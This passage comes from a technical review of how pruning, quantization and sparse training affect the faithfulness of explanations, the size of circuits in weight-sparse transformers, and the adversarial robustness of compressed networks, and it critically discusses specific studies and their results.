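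Retraining is the most obvious difference between Tan's study and the more favourable ones. It lets the remaining weights adapt and the network learn new features. The choice of weights to remove may already contain some of the information. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports that after pruning and resetting, neurons respond to simple concepts such as colours before any retraining.

### Retraining and the pruning method in medical images

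Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest comparison in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, which covers chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, two architectures, and pruning levels up to 95%. They tested magnitude pruning, random pruning and two gradient-based methods, SNIP and GraSP, with three random starts for each configuration.

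Stability was measured as the intersection over union between the brightest 20% of each pruned network's Grad-CAM map and the brightest 20% of the unpruned network's map. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.11. Magnitude pruning left the maps almost identical at low pruning levels, but at high levels both the maps and the predictions collapsed. With SNIP, the maps changed gradually as pruning increased. With GraSP, they changed immediately and then stayed fairly steady. Random pruning ruined the maps early.

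Faithfulness, measured as AOPC, held up at all pruning levels for SNIP and GraSP but collapsed at high levels for magnitude pruning. Accuracy fell sooner for rare diseases than for common ones, but their explanations didn't consistently deteriorate sooner. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) similarly found that a subset of photographs was disproportionately sensitive to the removal of weights. These photographs were also harder for the unpruned network. Average explanation scores could hide large changes on such images.

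Khalid and colleagues credit SNIP's and GraSP's use of gradients for the better explanations under heavy pruning. However, they trained the SNIP and GraSP networks on the medical images after pruning, whereas they applied magnitude and random pruning to already trained networks and did not retrain them. This difference, which they mention in their methods, makes the comparison at high pruning levels nearly uninformative about the pruning scores. Frankle and Bau's magnitude-pruned networks, which were retrained, lost no accuracy with 83% of their weights removed.

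An AOPC near zero can also have a simpler cause than a bad map. Pruning may have damaged the network so badly that its output is nearly constant. Hiding any part of the image then has almost no effect, so every map scores near zero.

The study offers a clue to the mechanism. The table gives the share of near-zero gradients and activations at the layer that Grad-CAM uses, for chest X-rays at 95% pruning. Gradients below 0.0001 and activations below 0.01 count as near zero.

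| Network | ResNet-50, gradients | ResNet-50, activations | DenseNet-121, gradients | DenseNet-121, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 29.2% | 58.4% | 65.5% | 14.9% |
| SNIP | 30.0% | 48.7% | 76.2% | 51.1% |
| GraSP | 76.3% | 55.7% | 93.3% | 41.7% |
| Magnitude | 100.0% | 3.4% | 99.7% | 27.8% |
| Random | 96.5% | 32.1% | 97.9% | 67.2% |

After magnitude pruning, the units still fire but the class score hardly responds to them. Khalid and colleagues conclude that vanishing gradients, rather than vanishing activations, degrade the maps. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, so dividing all the gradients by a thousand would leave the map unchanged. The relative sizes of the gradients must have changed too. In DenseNet-121, GraSP left almost as many gradients near zero as random pruning did (93.3% versus 97.9%),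 yet its maps still highlighted meaningful regions.

### Language models with fewer layers

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers whose output most resembled their input. For each pruned model, they computed LIME and KernelSHAP scores for 200 texts from each of eight datasets, then measured comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better).

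Removing up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 points, but it could change the faithfulness scores far more. Removing eight layers from Llama-2 lowered its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 77.7% to 76.5%, while the comprehensiveness of its LIME explanations fell from 0.282 to 0.112. Their sufficiency also fell, from 0.092 to 0.072, but lower is better for this score.

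Both scores are differences in the model's confidence, so both shrink if pruning makes the model less confident. Tropeano and colleagues mention this as a partial explanation. Consistent with this, they found that the top-ranked words matched the words human annotators had marked as relevant about as well after pruning as before. The ranking of words therefore seems to change less than the faithfulness scores suggest.

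Some changes are too erratic to reflect a gradual loss of faithfulness, as the results for Llama-3 on BoolQ show:

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 82.3% | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 80.0% | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 80.7% | 0.373 | 0.110 |

The model with four layers removed is also missing the layer taken out of the model in the second row, yet its scores are close to the original's. The model with one layer removed also did worse than those in the adjacent rows on two sets of multiple-choice questions, so its measurements may be faulty. The study is good evidence that accuracy doesn't predict these faithfulness scores, and weaker evidence that pruned models have less faithful explanations.

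### Quantized networks

Quantization can cause problems for gradient methods. If a network rounds its activations, its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so the true gradient is zero at nearly every input. Software usually ignores the rounding in the backward pass, so the resulting map describes a smoother network than the one in use. Occlusion, LIME and other methods that only need outputs avoid this problem. Quantizing only the weights also avoids it, since the result is an ordinary network with slightly different weights.

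In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compared six full-precision models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, with weight-only quantized versions that store weights in 4 or 8 bits. The explanations were either texts the models wrote about their own answers or counterfactuals, which are small edits to the input that should change the model's answer.

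Two tests checked whether the written explanations were faithful. The hint test adds a cue that pushes the model towards an answer, and counts an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't reflect the cue. CC-SHAP compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation, and gives a score from −1 to 1. A counterfactual passes if it actually changes the model's answer.

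On average, faithfulness fell by up to 3.9% for written explanations and by 1.5% for counterfactuals, but a few declines were much larger. On the hint test, 4-bit quantization with GPTQ cut the score of Qwen2.5-14B from 90.0% to 41.8% on one dataset, from 94.3% to 49.4% on another and from 88.8% to 30.6% on a third. Without this combination of model and method, the average decline on the hint test would be 1.6 points instead of 3.4. Yet the same model's CC-SHAP value on the first dataset improved from 0.819 to 0.895.

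Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models preserve faithfulness better, but their results are mixed. On the hint test, quantization lowered Llama3's score by an average of 5.7 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.0 in the 70-billion one. For Qwen2.5, the drop was 0.6 points in the smallest model and 0.7 in the largest. On the first dataset, quantization lowered the CC-SHAP value from 0.74 to an average of 0.71 in the small Llama3 and 0.47 in the large one. The results do support choosing a large quantized model over a small full-precision one. Every quantized version of the largest Qwen2.5 scored at least 95.4% on the first dataset, compared with 90.2% for the smallest model at full precision.

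In one study, 48 participants rated explanations from full-precision models as up to 8.5% more trustworthy and coherent than those from quantized models. Language models used as judges didn't reproduce these ratings. The participants judged how the explanations read, so their ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Attributions as pruning scores

Engineers can also use attributions to decide what to remove, by scoring the parts of a network instead of the parts of an image. Molchanov and colleagues derived such a score from a Taylor expansion. Removing a unit sets its activation a to zero, which changes the loss L by approximately

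```
L(a = 0) − L(a)  ≈  − a · ∂L/∂a

score of the unit  =  average over images of  | a · ∂L/∂a |
```

This is gradient times input, with a unit's activation in place of a pixel and the loss in place of the class score. SNIP applies the same idea to each weight θ and removes the weights with the smallest |θ · ∂L/∂θ|.

The Taylor score can reverse the order given by magnitude. Suppose one weight is 0.5 with a loss gradient of 0.01, and another is 0.1 with a gradient of 0.4. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight first. SNIP removes the larger one first because its Taylor score is 0.005, compared with 0.04 for the smaller. At the end of training, the gradients from different images nearly cancel for every weight, so one has to take absolute values before averaging or compute the scores before the network has trained on the task.

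GraSP estimates how removing a weight would affect the network's ability to keep learning. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives, setting weight i to zero changes the squared length of g by about

```
change in ‖g‖²  ≈  − 2 · θ_i · (H·g)_i
```

A longer gradient means faster initial progress in training, so GraSP keeps the weights whose removal would shorten it most.

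Yeom and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead. They passed the class score back through the network for a set of reference images, summed each unit's relevance, and removed the units with the lowest totals. Where LRP reduces to gradient times input, it differs from the Taylor score mainly because it starts from the class score rather than the loss.

That difference matters for images the network already classifies well. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. If p is 0.999, this factor is only −0.001, so the image hardly affects the Taylor scores, and difficult images dominate the ranking. Relevance doesn't shrink like this, so typical images that the network classifies confidently still affect the ranking.

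Hatefi and colleagues extended relevance-based pruning to transformers and tuned the attribution method's settings for the best pruning results. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Image Understanding*, Yu (2024) presents X-Pruner, which learns importance scores during training. It gives each removable unit of a vision transformer a mask that measures the unit's contribution to each class, then learns a separate threshold for each layer. Yu reports more accurate pruning with less computation than existing methods that don't use explanations.

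A fair comparison with magnitude pruning would give every method the same data and the same retraining. Khalid and colleagues did not do this, so SNIP's advantage at 95% pruning doesn't show that its score is better. Attribution scores should matter most when the network isn't retrained after pruning, because retraining can compensate for poor pruning choices.

### Guiding quantization and distillation

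Rounding, like pruning, can set a weight to zero. Suppose the permitted values are multiples of 0.1 and a weight is 0.04. Ordinary rounding stores it as 0, which also makes the network sparser. Relevance-driven quantization adds a larger penalty for zeroing weights with high relevance, so this weight may become 0.1 if the output depends on it. Irrelevant weights go to zero more readily. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that compression guided by relevance could preserve accuracy better than methods based on magnitude.

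Choosing weights by their effect on the output doesn't ensure that compression preserves explanations. GPTQ uses second derivatives to limit the damage from rounding, yet it produced the worst failure in the study by Wang and colleagues.

Distillation can include the explanation in its objective. A student network trained only on the teacher's outputs is free to rely on other features. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data, a teacher that computes x1 and a student that computes x2 agree on every example, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Explanation-matching distillation adds a penalty for this:

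```
difference between the outputs  +  λ · ‖ student's map − teacher's map ‖²
```

With gradient maps, the penalty forces the student in this example to use x1. Matching gradients as well as outputs trains the student on how the teacher would respond to inputs near each training example, which the outputs alone don't show.

The benefit depends on the attribution method. If a map mostly reproduces the input image, as guided backpropagation's can, teacher and student will have similar maps even if they compute different things, and the penalty will have little effect. In related experiments by Noack and colleagues, a robust network's maps worked better as targets than shuffled maps, so a good target teaches the student something specific.

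### Whether good pruning shows that an attribution is faithful

A small drop in accuracy after removing the lowest-scoring units doesn't show that the attribution has correctly identified what the network uses. Magnitude pruning uses no images and explains no predictions, yet Frankle and Bau removed 83% of a network's weights with it without lowering accuracy.

Retraining further weakens the inference from successful pruning to accurate attribution, because the remaining units can compensate for removed units that the attribution wrongly scored as unimportant. Pruning also requires only that the scores identify the least important units on average over many images, whereas an explanation must identify the most important parts for one image. Hatefi and colleagues also tune the attribution method for pruning, which makes their result a less independent test of the method.

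A faithful score can even be a poor guide to pruning. In the function used earlier to compare attribution methods, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), either feature is enough to give an output of 1. If the two features are units that both equal 1, the Taylor score of each is 0, which correctly reflects that small changes have no effect. But removing both units because of these scores lowers the output to 0. Shapley values give each unit 1/2, which doesn't show that one of them is redundant. Recomputing the Taylor scores after each removal helps only partly, because once x1 is gone, x2 is at the corner of the ReLU, where the slope changes from 1 to 0, and its score depends on which slope the software uses.

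Removing the highest-scoring units first is more informative than removing the lowest-scoring first. *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations* (2022) tried both on a network that classifies images from a planetary rover, ranking the 3,894 neurons that ever activated. Accuracy fell quickly when the highest-ranked neurons were removed first. Removing the lowest-ranked first did much less damage, but so did removing neurons at random, so a network staying accurate after its low-scoring neurons are pruned is only weak evidence that those scores are correct.

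The same study ranked neurons by how much they supported one category, "drill hole". Removing the top 400 reduced accuracy on drill holes to zero and left the other categories unaffected. Magnitude pruning or general damage to the network would be unlikely to cause such a selective failure, so this is much better evidence that the attribution had found neurons the network uses for drill holes.

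## Networks trained with sparse weights to make them easier to understand

To make a network easier to understand, researchers keep most of its weights at zero during training, so that it has to learn to work with few connections. The network then takes far more compute to train and run. Pruning, by contrast, removes weights from a network that learned with all of them in place.

A channel is one position in the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. In an ordinary transformer with 2,048 channels, a neuron has a weight for each channel, and nobody can tell what the neuron responds to by looking at 2,048 weights. If only two of the weights are non-zero, one for a channel that indicates opening brackets and one for a channel that indicates quotation marks, we can work out what the neuron does from those two connections.

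Sparse weights also discourage superposition. If a concept is represented across ten channels, every neuron that uses it needs ten non-zero weights, but only one if the concept has its own channel. When the number of non-zero weights is tightly limited, giving a concept its own channel leaves more of them for everything else.

### Training the models and isolating a circuit

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually from 100% to its final value, usually over the first half of training. They still computed gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight could return if an update made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was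 non-zero. They also limited the activations so that about 1 in 4 was non-zero.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set, or `+=` if it is a string.

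The circuit for a task consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the token's list. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit, the team learned a number τ for each node that decides whether the node stays:

```
activation of node i  =  its actual value               if τ_i > 0
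                         its average over training text  otherwise

minimise   task loss  +  c · (number of nodes kept)
```

Switching a node on or off is a sudden step with no useful gradient, so the search uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The goal is to find the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, at which the right token typically gets a probability of about 86%.

A circuit found this way is sufficient for the task because it reaches the target loss with every other node fixed at its average. To test whether the circuits were also necessary, the team fixed only the circuit's nodes at their averages and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks dropped severely.

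They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps. First, two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One, the quote detector, is positive for both single and double marks. The other, the quote type classifier, is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

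An attention head then copies the quote type to the end of the string. The head multiplies a number from the current token (the query) by a number from each earlier token (the key), and the softmax of these products determines how much of each token's value it takes. Here the query is a positive constant, the key is the quote detector and the value is the quote type. If the product were 10 at the opening mark and 0 at 99 other tokens, the opening mark would get 99.6% of the attention. The head's output is therefore positive if the opening mark is double and negative if it is single, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

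The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in the whole model, 9 of which the circuit uses. Because there are so few, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied closely, which have more connections to the rest of the model. They chose all three for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day.

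### A weakness found by reading a circuit

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. An attention head in the circuit attends equally to all tokens and averages a signal that is high at opening brackets. A second head produces two closing brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

With k opening brackets among n tokens, the average is proportional to k/n. Suppose the model's threshold corresponds to k/n = 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens gives 0.05, so the model wrongly closes it with one bracket.

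Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in both the complete and pruned models. They also correctly predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets. These predictions are good evidence that they understood the circuit, although their description leaves out some parts that seemed redundant.

Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so studying the sparse model had revealed a weakness in models that nobody had analyzed. The shared errors are weaker evidence that the dense models count brackets in the same way, since they could fail on long lists for other reasons.

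### Why the sparsity does not save computing

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. As with magnitude pruning, the zeros save little time, because fast chips load solid blocks of a matrix and multiply them in dedicated units. On the H100, a common AI chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Scattered non-zero weights don't form solid blocks, so a program that multiplies only those weights has to use the slower part of the chip.

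Training is also inefficient. It starts with a dense network, and every step computes gradients for all the weights to decide which ones to keep. Many neurons stop responding to any input during training.

Sparse weights guarantee that the interactions between features are sparse, at what *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls a "terrible cost". Sparse autoencoders work on existing models and avoid this cost, but they only make activations sparse, so a feature can still depend on many others.

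Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off between capability and interpretability by comparing the models' loss on ordinary code with the average number of edges in their task circuits. In a model of fixed total size, allowing fewer non-zero weights gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller, because the same number of weights could be spread over more possible positions, with fewer per neuron. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

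The team found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For comparison, GPT-2 small has 124 million weights. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this limit and the cost of training as open problems.

### Whether a smaller circuit means better understanding

The size of a circuit can be measured by counting its nodes or the edges between them. If each of 20 nodes takes input from the same 20 others, the circuit has 400 edges, while a sparse circuit with the same 40 nodes might have 30. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found that pruning vision transformers after training reduced the number of weights in their circuits for image classes, but not the number of nodes. With 70% and 90% of the model's weights removed, the circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as those in the dense model.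 The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes, and the share in the pruned models was slightly higher, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

Training with sparse weights seems to do more than this. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on simple English stories, measuring circuit size by the number of nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

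A circuit's size also depends on how much of the model's behaviour it has to reproduce. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, further trained one copy of GPT-2 small ordinarily and another adversarially, then looked for the circuits that choose the right name in a sentence with two people. Reproducing 85% of the preference for the right name took 1,000 edges in each model. Reproducing 95% took 16,000 edges in the ordinary model and 2,000 in the adversarially trained one. Gao and colleagues compare circuits over a range of losses to avoid relying on a single level.

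A task may not have a single smallest circuit, either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it circuit non-uniqueness when two different circuits preserve a model's performance within the same tolerance. A search can also stop too early. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with three components where removing any one breaks the circuit, but removing a particular pair does not. This can happen when two components cancel each other out.

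Drori's main objection is that a small circuit may not be what the model uses. To test this, Drori searched for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second person. The search often found circuits that failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right in 81% of those cases.

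Part of the problem is that the model rescales its activations to a standard size. When pruning removes most nodes, this rescaling amplifies the few that remain. Preventing the amplification made the circuits much larger but didn't always make them generalise better.

Drori points out that these results show a flaw in the search for circuits, not necessarily in sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its values on other text. Correctly predicting how the complete model behaves on new inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists, is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit.

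### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove one weight, run the model on a large amount of text and find the places where its predictions change most. This doesn't require choosing a task or searching for a circuit. A language model then writes 100 short Python functions meant to identify these places from the nearby tokens. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the function checks only whether the current token is "import" or "from".

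Each function gets a score based on what happens when the weight works in only some places:

```
recovery = share of the damage undone if the weight works only where
           the function says it matters
inverse  = share undone if the weight works only everywhere else
score    = the smaller of  recovery  and  1 − inverse
```

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it at the positions the function selects reduces the increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. With an inverse of 0.2, the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, a function that selects every position would get a perfect score.

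The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passed only if the function worked reliably on ten more samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. About 2% of the sparse model's weights are non-zero, so it has about 200 non-zero weights per 10,000. About 19 of these have a reliable description, which leaves about 180 unexplained. The dense model has more weights with a reliable description, about 150 per 10,000, but leaves about 9,850 unexplained.

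These functions describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most depend on only one token or its immediate neighbours. Using a different language model to write them changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but did not change the order of the four models.

### Linking sparse models to existing ones

Because of the cost, Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to reach the level of the leading dense ones, so they tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models at each layer. They also trained for predictions that match the dense model's when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

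In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to another channel, on a different task, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. The researchers picked both channels by hand, so this is early evidence that a bridge can be used to find meaningful directions in a dense model. It doesn't establish that the two models reach their answers in the same way.

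Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's own weights. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices A and B, which are sparse rather than thin as in low-rank approximation:

```
minimise   average over activations h of  ‖ h·W − h·A·B ‖²
with at most K non-zero entries in A and B together
```

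Column i of A and row i of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in each of several language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Circuits built from these units generally needed fewer connections than circuits from two other methods when the replacements predicted text equally well.

They also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small, which gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start, with the same number of non-zero weights (26.8 million), reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2 itself, and the sparse training used 2.9 billion. Both models had about a third as many non-zero weights as the original matrices, so the comparison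 is weak evidence about models with 1 non-zero weight in 1,000.

A decomposition doesn't reveal a unique set of parts inside the dense model. Yan and colleagues note that the units can depend on the sample text, the starting point and the permitted number of non-zero entries. The circuits also describe the replacement, which can behave differently from the dense model on some inputs.

Training with sparse weights may be less necessary for understanding models than these researchers assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. They compared neurons with autoencoders, not with models trained to have sparse weights, so such training might still give smaller circuits.

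## Whether compressed networks are easier to attack

People usually compress networks to save memory and computation rather than to make them readable. The standard accuracy check doesn't measure whether the smaller network is easier to attack, and there are plausible arguments both that it is and that it isn't.

Compression could make a network harder to attack by removing fragile detail. Suppose a linear score has one weight of 1 and a thousand weights of 0.01. An attacker who can change every input by 0.1 can shift the score by 0.1 through the large weight and by 1 through the small ones. Pruning the small weights cuts the largest possible shift from 1.1 to 0.1. If those weights mostly picked up faint patterns, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' invented task, the classifier loses a little accuracy and gains a lot of robustness.

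Compression could also reduce robustness by removing capacity. A robust classifier has to give the right label throughout a small region around each image, which requires a more complicated decision boundary. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Pruning* that such a boundary is harder to keep with fewer parameters.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned the capacity argument into a theorem. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the Euclidean length of the input change that causes it. If L is small, no small attack can move the output far. The theorem is about functions with p adjustable weights, fitted to n examples of d numbers each. It has three premises:

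- The weights stay below a limit that grows at most polynomially with n and d, and a small change in the weights has a limited effect on the outputs.
- The inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function gives nearly the same output for most inputs. High-dimensional normal distributions have this property, as do uniform distributions on a sphere.
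- The labels are partly random, with an average variance σ² that the inputs can't explain.

With high probability, every function in the family then obeys this rule:

```
if the average squared training error is at most σ² − g,
then   L  ≥  (g/σ) · √( n·d / p )     up to constants and logarithmic factors
```

A training error below σ² means the function has memorized some of the noise. About n weights are enough to memorize, but under the rule L must then be at least of order √d, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Memorizing smoothly, with L around 1, takes about n·d weights.

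The proof first considers a single function and random labels of 1 and −1. Isoperimetry makes it hard for a smooth function to output both values often, so the chance that this function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p weights contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least nd/p.

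Bubeck and Sellke also prove a version for sparse weights, in which the number of non-zero weights replaces p, apart from a logarithmic factor. Removing 99% of the weights therefore raises the minimum L about tenfold. Distilling a large network into a small one doesn't avoid the limit unless the large network is exponentially large.

But a higher minimum doesn't mean that pruning makes a particular network more fragile, because the original network's L may already be far above the minimum for the pruned one. The theorem also doesn't apply if the network doesn't fit the noise, either because it was pruned or because training stopped early.

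Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with real data highly speculative. In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The theorem suggests that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters if the digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions. For ImageNet, assuming an effective dimension in the thousands, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than any robustly trained network had at the time. They also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions, which would require only about 560 million parameters, a size that robust ImageNet networks had already reached.

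The theorem also depends on its assumption about the inputs. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), when the inputs come from a general distribution, a number of weights proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit. The original theorem applies to squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work extended such results to common classification losses.

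### How concentrated weights amplify an attack

The theorem covers only the number of weights, not how they are arranged. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) study the arrangement in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They call a layer compressible if a few neurons, or a few directions, account for most of its weight, so that an engineer could remove the rest with little loss of performance.

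The directions are perpendicular, and the singular values of the layer's weight matrix W are the factors by which W stretches inputs along them. The largest singular value, written ‖W‖₂, is the most that W can stretch any input. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and also of the squared singular values.

If a 100-by-100 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10 and all its singular values are equal, each is 1, and no perturbation grows as it passes through the layer. If the matrix has the same norm but rank one, its only non-zero singular value is 10, and a perturbation along the corresponding input direction grows tenfold. Random noise is typically amplified by a factor of 1 in both cases, because little of it points in the rank-one matrix's sensitive direction.

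Barsbey and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the largest singular value of an h-by-h matrix:

```
‖W‖₂  ≤  [ (1 − ε) / (1 − β) ] · ( √h / k ) · ‖W‖_F

‖W‖₂  ≥  √( (1 − h·ε²) / k ) · ‖W‖_F
```

Here k is the number of leading singular values, ε is the share of the sum of all singular values that lies outside those k, and the k-th singular value is (1 − β) times the largest. The table applies the bounds to three matrices with h = 100 and ‖W‖_F = 10. In each matrix, k is the number of non-zero singular values, so ε is zero, and those values are all equal, so β is zero.

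| Non-zero singular values | Largest amplification | Typical amplification of random noise | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 values of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 values of 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 value of 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

For the rank-one matrix, the upper bound is ten times too high. Its proof replaces the sum of the singular values with √h times the Frobenius norm, and the two are equal only when all the singular values are the same. The largest singular value can't exceed the Frobenius norm, which is 10 here, so 10 is a better upper bound for all but the first matrix, and it requires no theorem about compressibility. An upper bound also can't prove that compressibility does harm, since it only limits how large the amplification can be. The lower bound, which Barsbey and colleagues put in an appendix, is the better argument because, at a fixed Frobenius norm,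 it shows that the largest amplification must increase as the weight is concentrated in fewer directions.

Attacks that may change every pixel by a small amount exploit large neurons instead. As in the dual-norm argument, their effect on a neuron depends on the sum of its absolute weights. If all 10,000 weights in the matrix have size 0.1, each neuron's sum is 10. If only one neuron has nonzero weights, and its 100 weights all have size 1, its sum is 100. If that neuron has a single nonzero weight of size 10, its sum is 10 again. The Frobenius norm is 10 in all three cases. Sparsity within a neuron can therefore offset the harm from having a few dominant neurons.

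All these comparisons hold the Frobenius norm fixed, so shrinking some singular values means enlarging others. Deleting singular values from a trained matrix lowers the norm and leaves the remaining values unchanged. If an engineer keeps only one of the 100 equal values, the matrix has rank one and its Frobenius norm falls from 10 to 1, but its largest amplification is still 1. The danger comes from training that concentrates the weight in a few singular values, including training meant to make later pruning easy.

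Successive layers in a deep network multiply each other's amplification only if their sensitive directions line up. Two of the rank-one layers could amplify a perturbation a hundredfold, or cancel it if the first layer's output is perpendicular to the direction the second responds to. Barsbey and colleagues add a term for this alignment to their bound for the whole network. On a two-class version of MNIST, the resulting bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the extra loss that attacks caused, though it was about ten times as large.

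### Experiments with compressible networks

Barsbey and colleagues made networks compressible by adding a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, or by building layers from low-rank factors. They mostly attacked the networks without pruning them, to separate the effect of compressibility from that of a particular pruning method.

The table covers two pretrained image transformers trained further with the neuron penalty, ViT on CIFAR-10 and Swin on photographs of house numbers. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

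| Strength of the penalty | ViT, clean | ViT, under attack | Swin, clean | Swin, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

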